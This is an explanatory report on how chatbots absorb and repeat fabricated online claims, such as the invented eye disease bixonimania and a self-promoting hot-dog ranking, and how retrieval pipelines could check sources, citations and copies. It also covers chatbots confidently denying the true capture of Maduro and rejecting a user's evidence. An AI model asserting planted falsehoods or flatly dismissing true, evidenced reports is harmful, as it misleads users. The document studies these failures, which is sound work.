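A checker could recover some of the missing dates by using a model whose training cutoff predates the article. A model trained only on text from before January 2023 could not have learned about Amberlihisar from the Wikipedia article or from anything copied from it. If such a model accurately described the fortress, the name must have come from another source. Its failure to recognise the name would be weaker evidence, because the model might not have learned about a real fortress.

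## Planted fabrications and deployed chatbots

Most laboratory tests use models that can draw only on their training, but many everyday chatbots also search the web, so a published fabrication can appear in their answers even if no model has learned it. To see how easily this happens, a few people have posted harmless fabrications online and then asked chatbots about them.

### An eye condition invented in Gothenburg

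The best-documented case is bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it with her team. In a May 2026 interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she wanted to show her students how text on the web turns into a chatbot's answers. She also said the team had consulted doctors and patients to keep the experiment from doing harm.

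The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in the spring of 2024, starting with a blog post in March. On 26 April, the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) reported in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* that a program could recognise the condition's pink eyelids in photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), published ten days later, described a trial in which blue light caused the condition.

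The team filled the papers with warnings. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The second paper credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and to the University of Fellowship of the Ring. It also thanks two characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* and calls the participants "made-up" three times. Osmanovic Thunström recalled another line stating that the entire paper was made up.

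A reader who missed the jokes could still have noticed that the science was wrong. The second paper gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. It refers to people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale has six types, numbered I to VI. One table gives the exposed group an average pinkness score of 7 out of 10 before the trial, and the text reports an average rise of 3, so everyone in the group would have had to finish at the maximum.

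The first paper estimates that bixonimania affects 1 person in 90,000. If the photographs reflected that rate, a program that never diagnosed the condition would have been right about 99.999% of the time, so 92% accuracy would be poor.

Someone who read only the title and abstract of the second paper would miss most of this. The abstract has the wrong wavelengths and the strange skin types, and the title refers to an "r-BS design", but the made-up participants and comic funders appear only in the full text. A search system that gives a model short extracts from a page could easily leave them out.

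### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* names three chatbots that presented the invented disease, bixonimania, as real in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised people on whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions named the condition, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

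A chatbot that explains bixonimania when asked about it by name may not have picked up the team's posts. In Jung and Gonen's laboratory tests, models explained about a third of the invented names, although nobody had planted those names online. Copilot's remark could be the same sort of invention, since it contains only what a model might guess from an unfamiliar medical name. But if a chatbot replies "bixonimania" to someone who has mentioned only eyelids and blue light, it has almost certainly picked up the posts, because no model would arrive at that word by chance.

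Osmanovic Thunström also described symptoms without mentioning blue light at first. The chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It raised bixonimania only after she had rejected the likelier explanations and talked about screens and blue-light glasses. The chatbot probably wouldn't have mentioned the condition to a patient who asked a single question about pink eyelids.

The dates weaken the claim that chatbots overlooked Sideshow Bob. The second preprint did not exist in April 2024, and the first was online for only the last five days of that month. Unless the chatbots answered in those five days, they could have drawn only on the blog posts. Later answers are a fairer test because both preprints had been available for months by 2025. According to both Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine, chatbots might still have pointed a user describing the symptoms that year to bixonimania.

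Osmanovic Thunström emphasised Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. However, developers usually need months to train and release a model, so a post from March was very unlikely to be in the training data of a chatbot answering in April. Live search is a much more likely explanation for the earliest answers. By 2025 the source could have been search, training data or both, and she described no test that would distinguish between them.

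### A citation in a medical journal

In November 2024 the invented condition bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, reported on 250 patients at an Indian hospital who had dark skin around their eyes. In their discussion they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this condition, linked it to blue light and cited the second preprint.

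The false claim takes up one sentence, so it resembles a hoax fact more than a hoax article. It also suited the paper's argument, since a condition caused by screens would help explain why patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. But the researchers' own observations did not support the claim, because bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink and the colours they recorded were brown, brownish black and bluish grey.

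Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that scientists had not read the preprint. They may have read only the abstract or found the reference through a chatbot, but the published paper does not show which.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. This is plausible because a journal article looks like independent support, as newspaper stories did for the toaster's supposed inventor. But the article appeared seven months after the chatbots' first answers, so it can't explain those, and she gave no figures comparing answers before and after it.

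*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Preprints.org, which hosted both preprints, had taken ten days to approve the first and two days to post the second. It withdrew the second on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it. In its notice on Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), it gave the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content".

Medical journals can make this kind of mistake without chatbots. Retraction Watch (2025) reported the retraction of six case reports, including one on a young man with "ectopia cordis interna", or tin man syndrome, which began as an April Fools' joke. According to the retraction notice, that report's authors were "unable to provide the necessary documentation".

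Live audiences also have trouble spotting fabrications. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, an essay by two Cambridge social scientists, describes an event at which spectators tried to identify the frauds among several speakers. One fraud, Joyce, was a real researcher who had falsified her results. She is Nigerian and presented research on Nigerian communities, which helped to convince people. One spectator thought she sounded "very considered and genuine". A background check would have cleared her, as it would have cleared Zhemao on Chinese Wikipedia.

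### An invented hot-dog ranking

Early in 2026 a BBC reporter ran a quicker test. He posted a made-up ranking on his own website that placed him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating it, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not.

A delay of less than a day rules out training data, so this test shows more clearly than the bixonimania test where the falsehood came from. It is also easier for a chatbot to fail, because nobody else had ranked journalists in this way and a search on the subject would have found his page and little else. Pink eyelids have several well-documented causes, which is probably why bixonimania came up last.

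A planted claim is therefore most likely to succeed when no other source answers the question. Competing sources do not always prevent this, however. Google briefly repeated the false report of Sam Altman's death, although the web has many accurate pages about him.

Claude may have done better because it recognised that a single self-promoting page was poor evidence, because it didn't search, or because its search missed the page. Only the first would mean that it had checked the claim's plausibility.

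### How the inventions score on the encyclopedia signals

The signals from the hoax records would have raised suspicion about all three inventions. In the table, a dash means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Signal | Bixonimania | Hot-dog ranking | Tin man syndrome report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Warning: no earlier work, nonexistent university | Mixed: a real journalist, but ranking himself | – |
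| Earlier mentions | Warning: none before March 2024 | Warning: none | Warning: the source was a joke |
| Independent sources | Warning: one team wrote everything until a journal copied it | Warning: one page | Warning: no records of the patient |
| Connection to known things | Reassuring: real skin complaints and a familiar worry about screens | Reassuring: a real profession | – |
| Name and text | Warning: jokes, wrong wavelengths, impossible skin types | Warning: comic subject | Reassuring: an ordinary title for a case report |

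Searching for earlier mentions would have been especially useful against bixonimania. At 1 case in 90,000 people, about 90,000 people worldwide would have it, and dermatologists would probably have written about some of them before 2024. The second preprint seems to answer this objection, because three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles. Two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the name anywhere. None of the three papers exists, but a checker who counted the references without looking them up would have been reassured.

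Counting sources would have been misleading in the same way. By the end of 2024, a search could have turned up two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. But the posts and preprints all came from one team, which was lying, and the journal article relied on the second preprint, so the five amounted to a single source.

The jokes are less typical of real fabrications. Osmanovic Thunström's team included them so that a careful reader would not be deceived, but someone trying to sell a fake treatment would leave them out. A failure on bixonimania is more worrying because the clues were unusually plain. However, a system could also pass such a test by spotting the jokes and still accept a forgery without them.

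### How often, and by what route?

A planted fabrication can prove that a failure is possible, but it is very little evidence of how common the failure is. Osmanovic Thunström did not report how many conversations she held or how many of them ended with a chatbot naming bixonimania. Three chatbots that repeat the same blog post are also not three independent results, particularly if they use the same search index.

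Publication makes the problem worse, because a reporter has no story if chatbots don't repeat the fabrication. Suppose chatbots repeat only 5% of planted fabrications and 40 people each plant one. The chance that at least one is repeated is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Readers would hear only about the successes and might conclude that chatbots will repeat almost anything.

These tests also lack a comparison with names that nobody posted. An experimenter could invent two similar names, publish one, keep the other offline and ask about both many times:

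effect of posting = share of answers that accept the posted name − share that accept the unposted name

If chatbots accepted the posted name 60% of the time and the unposted one 33% of the time, posting would account for 27 of the 60 percentage points. The other 33 would come from the models' tendency to explain whatever they are asked about.

The experimenter could find the route by asking the same model the same questions with web search on and off. If it gives details from the posts only when it can search, they came from live search. If it also gives them without searching, they must have been in its training data. The route matters because a search engine can drop a withdrawn page within days, while a model keeps what it has learned until its developer retrains or replaces it.

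It would also be useful to test chatbots on a real disease that doctors first described last month, because it too would have few mentions and few independent sources. Without that control, a chatbot that ignored every new disease would get a perfect score on bixonimania, even though it would be useless to the first patients with a real new disease.

After the press reported the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to describe bixonimania as invented. That is better for users, but it is weak evidence that the systems have become more careful. The web now has many articles calling the condition fake, along with a Wikipedia entry, so a chatbot that repeats what it finds would give the right answer. Testing whether the chatbots themselves have changed would require a new fabrication.

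Old Wikipedia hoaxes raise the same difficulty, and it is unclear how often current models repeat them. A correct answer about Alan MacMasters would prove little, because newspapers have reported that he was a hoax. Asking who invented the electric toaster, where, and when, without naming him, would be a better test. A model may have learned that MacMasters is fictional and still answer Edinburgh and 1893, which it could have learned from an uncorrected book.

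## Turning the signals into retrieval checks

Chatbots using live search repeated the invented hot-dog ranking within a day. The same search could have shown that the ranking had a single source, written by the man ranked first. A retrieval pipeline could look up a counterpart to most of the signals in the hoax records.

| Encyclopedia signal | What to look up | Data needed | Furthest test so far |
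|---|---|---|---|
| Creator history | Past accuracy of the author or site | Several checkable facts from the same source | Ordinary websites, not hoaxes |
| Prior mentions | Independent mentions older than the claim | Archives with dates that the author cannot change | Within Wikipedia; a proposal for the wider web |
| Link coherence | Fit with known facts | A knowledge graph that includes the things named | Simple statements about well-known things |
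| References | Whether a cited work exists and supports the claim | Catalogues of papers, books, places or species, and the works themselves | Existence of scholarly papers, with many false alarms |
| All of these | Whether several sources share one origin | Full texts and dates | False claims inserted into real news articles |

Only the last row comes close to an end-to-end test, one that goes from documents to a verdict on claims the experimenters knew to be false. Running all the checks together on encyclopedia hoaxes is still a proposal.

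### The record of a site

Wikipedia records the age and edits of every account, but the wider web has no equivalent record, so a pipeline has to assess a site by what that site has published before.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) did this at Google with 2.8 billion facts that programs extracted from over two billion web pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The method starts by assuming that every site is right 80% of the time. It estimates which facts are true based on the sites, re-estimates each site's accuracy based on those facts, and repeats both steps several times. It also allows for mistakes by the extraction programs, which were far more common than mistakes on the pages.

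The researchers checked 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. None of the other 15 failed for publishing falsehoods. Most contained only trivial facts, such as the language of the films on a Hindi film site. Accuracy also differed considerably from popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

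A site needs about five extracted facts before its score is informative, and 74% of individual pages had fewer. Pooling a site's pages helps, but a hoaxer's new blog would still have no score. A hoax on a generally accurate site would benefit from the site's good record, as the Jar'Edo Wens article would have on Wikipedia.

The method also has no way to conclude that something does not exist. In its simpler form, it assumes that each question has one true answer and n possible false ones. If k sites of accuracy A all give the same answer, and no site gives another, then:

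P(the answer is right) = Aᵏ ÷ [Aᵏ + n × ((1 − A) ÷ n)ᵏ]

With A = 0.8 and n = 10, if one site names a builder for an imaginary fortress, the formula gives that builder an 80% probability of being correct. A second site naming the same builder raises this to 99.4%, even if it copied the first, because the formula treats the sites as independent. Dong and colleagues knew about this problem, but nobody had made the existing methods for detecting copying work for billions of sources.

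### Whether models act on a source's record

A pipeline could attach an accuracy score to every document, but the score would help only if the model that writes the answer gave it some weight. Early results were discouraging. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed each model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side the model took. The Llama 2 version of the dataset had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

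When the researchers added a line at the top of a passage saying it was about the question, the passage won substantially more often. Adding scientific references made little difference or made the passage win less often. The models' input did not include web addresses or dates, so the experiment tested how they respond to a passage's text, not to its publisher's reputation.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, and attributed the facts to named but made-up governments, newspapers, individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to both individuals and social media users.

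All the models reversed this preference when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, favouring it over the government's. The average shift was 30 percentage points, but only 6 when the claim appeared once and was credited to two users, so the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

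Newer models differ widely. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree, one having been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed. Nothing else distinguished the sources, so the sensible response was to follow the better record.

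| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified the more reliable source when asked, but reliability had no effect on its choices. Asking a model whether a site is trustworthy is therefore a poor test of whether it will discount the site's claims. An explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of reliability by 39 and 47 points in two other Qwen models of the same size but had almost no effect on a smaller one, so a developer would have to test the rule on the model that will use it.

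### Dated mentions and empty searches

A pipeline can check how old the first web mention is only if it has dates that the author could not have changed, such as dates from newspaper archives, library catalogues or stored copies of web pages. The date on a document is not enough, as the imaginary 2023 papers cited for bixonimania show.

PhantomBench's search of 3.4 billion documents resembles a check for prior mentions, but it counted appearances of a name regardless of when each was written or whether they were independent. Jung and Gonen also remark, without giving figures, that chatbots with web search often abstain on invented names, "likely because the search returns zero matches".

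They also explain why search does not solve the problem. A search for a rare but real term may return a few results, and the model may still make things up. Searches in languages other than English may find too little about real things, so the model abstains when it should answer. Some users, including those in health care and national security, may be unable to let a model search at all for privacy or safety reasons.

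Planted claims add another difficulty because a search for them returns results. A chatbot that abstains only when it finds nothing would have abstained on bixonimania in February 2024 but might not have in April, after the blog posts appeared. A chatbot that checked the dates of its sources would have treated those posts as the claim under investigation and looked for older sources.

### Fit with a knowledge graph

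A knowledge graph is a network of facts in which the nodes are things and the links are relations between them. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, built one from the information boxes in Wikipedia articles, with 3 million nodes and about 23 million links. To score a statement that connects two things, they looked for the best path between them:

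score = 1 ÷ (1 + ln k₁ + ln k₂ + …)

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the link counts of the things along the path. A direct link scores 1. A path through one obscure thing with 10 links scores 0.30, while a path through a country with 100,000 links scores only 0.08, because almost anything can be connected through a country.

The researchers tested the method on sets of statements, such as those pairing every world capital with every country. They first removed the links that stated the right answers, so the program had to rely on indirect paths. A true statement outscored a false one 95% of the time for films and their directors, 98% for US presidents and their spouses, and 95% for world capitals. For US state capitals, the figure was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

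The method ignores the type of relation, so "Mehmed built this fortress" and "Mehmed destroyed this fortress" get the same score. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017) improved on this by favouring paths made of relations similar to the one in the claim.

For hoaxes, a more serious limitation is that both things must already be in the graph. In a harder test, on people's degrees and institutional affiliations, Ciampaglia and colleagues excluded anyone with three or fewer links, and an invented fortress has none. A checker could instead score the connections among the real things in the story, such as the sultan, the city and the war. That would be closer to the link coherence that helped expose hoaxes on Wikipedia, but it is only a proposal.

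Newer methods use language models to judge such statements. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) turns each statement into a sentence, so a classifier has text to work with even when a search finds none. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) has a model gather evidence with a set of tools before judging the statement. Both check whether a relation is correct, which is not quite the same as checking whether its subject exists.

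An entity's absence from a knowledge graph proves little. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a collection of 38 million facts drawn from a language model. Web searches confirmed the large majority of the sampled entities that were missing from Wikidata.

### Looking up references

Many programs now check whether a cited paper exists. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes one that looks up each reference in three large scholarly databases, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents another that runs offline on an ordinary laptop.

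In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such programs on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, ranging from wrong authors to works that could not be traced.

| Program | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
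| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones, so its alarms did not help tell them apart on this test. It is designed for papers in one conference format, which may have hurt its results. The other programs' alarms were informative, but about half were wrong, partly because the programs misread PDF files and no database is complete. The rates are rough because the references came from only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problems.

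In ordinary publications, false alarms at this rate would far outnumber the fabrications caught. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations among 97.1 million references, or about 1 in 24,000. At that frequency, a million references would include about 42 fabrications. If CheckIfExist's rates held, the program would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag nearly 480,000 sound references.

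The audit used a stricter test, counting a reference as fabricated only if its identifying number led to a different work and its title was missing from the main databases. People then checked a share of the results. Requiring two independent faults misses some fabrications but greatly reduces false alarms.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) deals with gaps in the databases differently. It measures the share of cited titles that cannot be found, then subtracts the share that could not be found before chatbots were in use. The difference is an estimate of how many references are invented. This works for a large collection, but it can't show whether a particular untraceable reference is fake or just missing from the databases.

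Expert readers do not reliably catch invented references either. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a scan of 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The scan found 100 invented citations, each of which had passed three to five reviewers.

The same idea could extend to other registries, though Badalova and Mayr's error rates would not carry over. Species may be the easiest case, because under the rules of zoology a new name counts only once it is published. Mustelodon, an invented fossil mammal, had a Wikipedia article for almost 15 years, but if it were real, there should have been an original paper naming it. Places are harder because a list of modern place names may well omit a real fortress that fell into ruin centuries ago.

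A retrieval check has to confirm that the cited work exists and that it contains the information attributed to it. Most of the articles Wiki Education flagged cited real sources that did not contain the information. Genuine articles have this fault too. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) compared 1,500 biographies with their publicly accessible sources and found no support there for a sizable fraction of the claims. An unsupported sentence is therefore a reason to correct an article, but weak evidence that its subject is imaginary.

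Several tools for Wikipedia only look for claims that lack a reference. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes one evaluated in ten languages. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) covered 18 languages and found that small models trained for the task beat larger ones that were only given instructions. Such a tool should have flagged Jar'Edo Wens, which had no sources. It would have flagged much less in the Amberlihisar article, which had 22 references.

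### Counting origins instead of pages

Each of these checks can go wrong when several sources repeat one claim, which is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy in another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication.

They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, in reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true.

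| Model | Accepted after one report | After three identical copies | After three copies and a note that all came from one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies had a very large effect on the two small models, and telling them about the common source made no clear difference. The increases for the Gemini models could be chance. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims, but it also rejected every true claim about invented people. It had accepted most of the false claims when given a single report, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than counting the three copies as one report.

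Commercial search assistants have a similar problem. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had all passed a correctness check. In 33% of them, the cited pages traced back to too few independent origins, so a reader who counted the links would have overestimated the evidence.

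Training can improve how a model uses sources. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small model for citing independent sources and handling conflicts between them, without changing the documents it received. On 512 questions, the share of answers that were based on at least two independent origins rose from 31% to 62%, as judged by a separate model. The reward covered only sourcing, so the result does not show that the answers became more accurate.

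Metales and colleagues tried a simpler remedy: they grouped the copies and showed the model one report from each group. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran working detectors on them to find copies. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9% when the reports were copies, 14% when a language model had reworded them, and 34% when the rewriting also added invented details. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

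They used two kinds of detector. One looks for shared runs of five words, and it found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the reworded ones. The other compares names, dates, numbers and quotations:

novelty = items in the later report that are not in the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

A score below 0.4 marks the later report as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

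Even a good detector can fail against many copies. If it catches each copy 92% of the time, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten. A checker that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources would then accept more than half of such false claims. Both detectors also fail when liars agree on a story and write it up separately, since neither account is a copy.

Treating related reports as one can also discard useful evidence, because a journalist who starts from a press release may check part of it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for reports whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ. Then k reports are worth:

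k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7, and five exact copies are worth 1. The formula is easy to apply once ρ is known, but a pipeline would have to guess it from the texts.

The same caution applies to AI agents that share a model or a collection of documents, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### A lock on the Severn

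An invented example, with invented probabilities, shows how the checks fit together. Suppose that in March 2026 a new web page describes Velling Lock as the first lock in England with hydraulic gates. According to the page, the engineer Thomas Arkwell opened it on the River Severn near Worcester in 1884. The page cites a 1902 journal article and a 1978 book.

This example assumes that 1 in 100 pages of this kind describes something invented. The pipeline first searches maps, newspapers and engineering journals from before March 2026, and finds nothing. This search would miss a real lock that was a national first perhaps 1 time in 20, so finding nothing raises the odds that the lock is invented by a factor of 20.

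It then looks up the references. The journal exists, but the cited pages contain an article about drains, and no library catalogue lists the book. On its own, this result might multiply the odds of a hoax by 18, if it happened with 90% of invented subjects and 5% of real ones. But a real lock that newspapers didn't mention would probably have badly catalogued sources too, so a factor of 6 is safer.

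| Check | Result | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the lock is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | – | 1% |
| Earlier mentions | None | 20 | 17% |
| References | Wrong pages and an untraceable book | 6 | 55% |
| Record of the site | Too few facts to score | 1 | 55% |
| Knowledge graph | Lock and engineer missing; river and city closely linked | 1 | 55% |

The graph does not help because anyone inventing a lock can choose a real river and a nearby city. At 55%, the pipeline should not call the lock real or a hoax. It could report what it searched and suggest checking the records of the river's navigation authority.

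By September, 11 more pages mention the lock. A local newspaper has run a story in which a councillor calls for a plaque, and six papers with the same owner have reprinted it. Three travel sites have published chatbot rewrites of the original page, and a tourist board has put the lock in a leaflet.

Nearly every check is now more reassuring. The original page cites the newspaper story, which exists and supports the claim. The newspaper has a long and mostly accurate record. Someone has added the lock to a public knowledge graph, where a direct link to its supposed engineer earns the highest possible score. If the pipeline treats each new page as three times as likely to appear if the lock is real, and treats the pages as independent, it divides the odds that the lock is invented by 3¹¹, or 177,147. The probability falls from 55% to about 1 in 146,000, although nobody has found any new evidence.

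Copy detection removes most of this error. The pipeline matches runs of words, which groups the six reprints with the newspaper story. One travel site's version contains ten names, dates and numbers, eight of them from the original page, so its novelty is 0.2 and the pipeline treats it as a copy. The other two travel pages score about the same. The newspaper story has 12 such items, six of them new, including the councillor and his plaque. Its novelty is 0.5, so it passes as an independent source. If the leaflet passes too, the two apparently independent sources divide the odds by 9, which leaves a 12% probability that the lock is invented.

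That is still far too low, and comparing the texts more carefully will not correct it. Someone has to ask what the journalist and the writer of the leaflet relied on. If both relied only on the web page, all 12 pages have one origin, and the probability returns to 55%. An 1886 map showing the lock would be stronger evidence than all the later pages together, if it came from an archive the hoaxer could not have altered.

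Checking dates is an easier safeguard when there is nobody to ask. Every page about the lock is from March 2026 or later, so any of the later ones could be based on the first. The pipeline can apply the same cut-off to its other checks by ignoring the newspaper story when it looks up references and using a copy of the knowledge graph saved before March.

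## True claims that look like hoaxes

A checker can avoid counting copies of a suspicious page as evidence by ignoring everything published after it, as in the Velling Lock example. That rule would fail for a real lock that opened last month, because it would exclude every genuine report of the lock. New things, recent events and people few have written about lack earlier mentions even when they are real. Wikipedia's editors have wrongly flagged hundreds of genuine articles as hoaxes.

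### Chatbots and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) describes how several chatbots responded when a journalist asked about the event that day. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service built on language models, suggested that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

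Claude also began by saying that the capture had not happened as of its training cutoff in January 2025. It then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Google's chatbot got the news right too.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Its training data would contain nothing about a capture in January 2026 whether or not one happened, so by Bayes' rule that absence should not have changed the odds that the report was true. Some doubt was still reasonable because countries seldom seize foreign presidents, but that was a reason to search.

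CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that ChatGPT probably got the answer wrong at first because it had not searched the web, rather than because of its training cutoff. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. More reports existed by then, but Claude had found plenty on the first day. Searches cost money and slow down the reply, so an automatic system decides which questions need one.

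Perplexity's explanation is more worrying for anyone designing a plausibility check. A spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this led the model to use less computing power on the answer. If so, a true claim was checked less thoroughly because it had a low plausibility score.

Giving a chatbot evidence may not help. In a Microsoft support forum post, *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, Coleman (2026) reported that the chatbot still called the capture fake news in May. It rejected his links to the *New York Times* and the Department of War, partly because it did not accept that the Department of Defense had a new name. This is one user's account, but it shows how outdated information about one subject can lead a chatbot to reject evidence about another.

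### Ordinary facts that changed

The capture of a president is an extreme case. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on more ordinary changes, such as a footballer's transfer or a company's new chief executive. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers reported. They asked the models open questions about these facts and also asked whether statements of the old and new facts were accurate.

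Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23% of the open questions correctly. With search, the seven model configurations in the controlled test answered 86% to 95% of them correctly. Search also raised accuracy on the true-or-false questions by 27 to 42 percentage points. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test built from fresh news, similarly found that turning off internet access cut the models' accuracy by 17 to 74.5 points.

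Search did not correct every mistake. When Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. In the controlled test, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had read only the extracts on the results page, compared with 1.3% when it had opened and cited a page.

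That difference could arise because models open pages for different kinds of question. A further experiment on 50 sports claims gives stronger evidence that reading the page matters. One model, Gemma 4 31B, endorsed 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers gave it the page. A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, made 16 errors in 49 when it had to find the page and still made 8 when given it.

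To see why some errors remained, the researchers estimated which answer the smaller model ranked highest at each stage of its processing. In the failures, the page influenced the model enough that the new club ranked above the old one for a while, but the old one overtook it in the final stages.

Without search, models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked about events spanning a long period to find the point at which each model's knowledge ended. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after that point, while a small Gemma 3 model declined only 13%.

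It would help if a model could recognise when a question is about a time after its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this indirectly by asking who last won or held various recurring titles. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer 54% of the questions, and their answers to the rest did not all imply the same year. Walters and colleagues included the current date in the instructions for every question and still found outdated answers.

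### Why fact-checking scores hide the problem

Three studies from 2025 compared the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, on earlier and later claims. Their results differ on whether it did worse on the later ones.

| Study | Earlier claims | Later claims |
|---|---|---|
| *RealFactBench* (2025) | 70% | 49% |
| *CANDY* (2025), on Chinese claims | 78% | 71% |
| *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) | 73% | 80% |

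The drop in *CANDY* is about five questions out of 70, which could easily be chance. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* offers one reason for its own surprising result, which is that claims made after the cutoff may be about earlier events.

The mix of true and false claims may matter more. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. If 85 of 100 recent claims are false, a model that rejects everything it does not recognise will be right 85% of the time but will reject all 15 true ones. Judged by overall accuracy, it would look better than a model that sometimes says it doesn't know.

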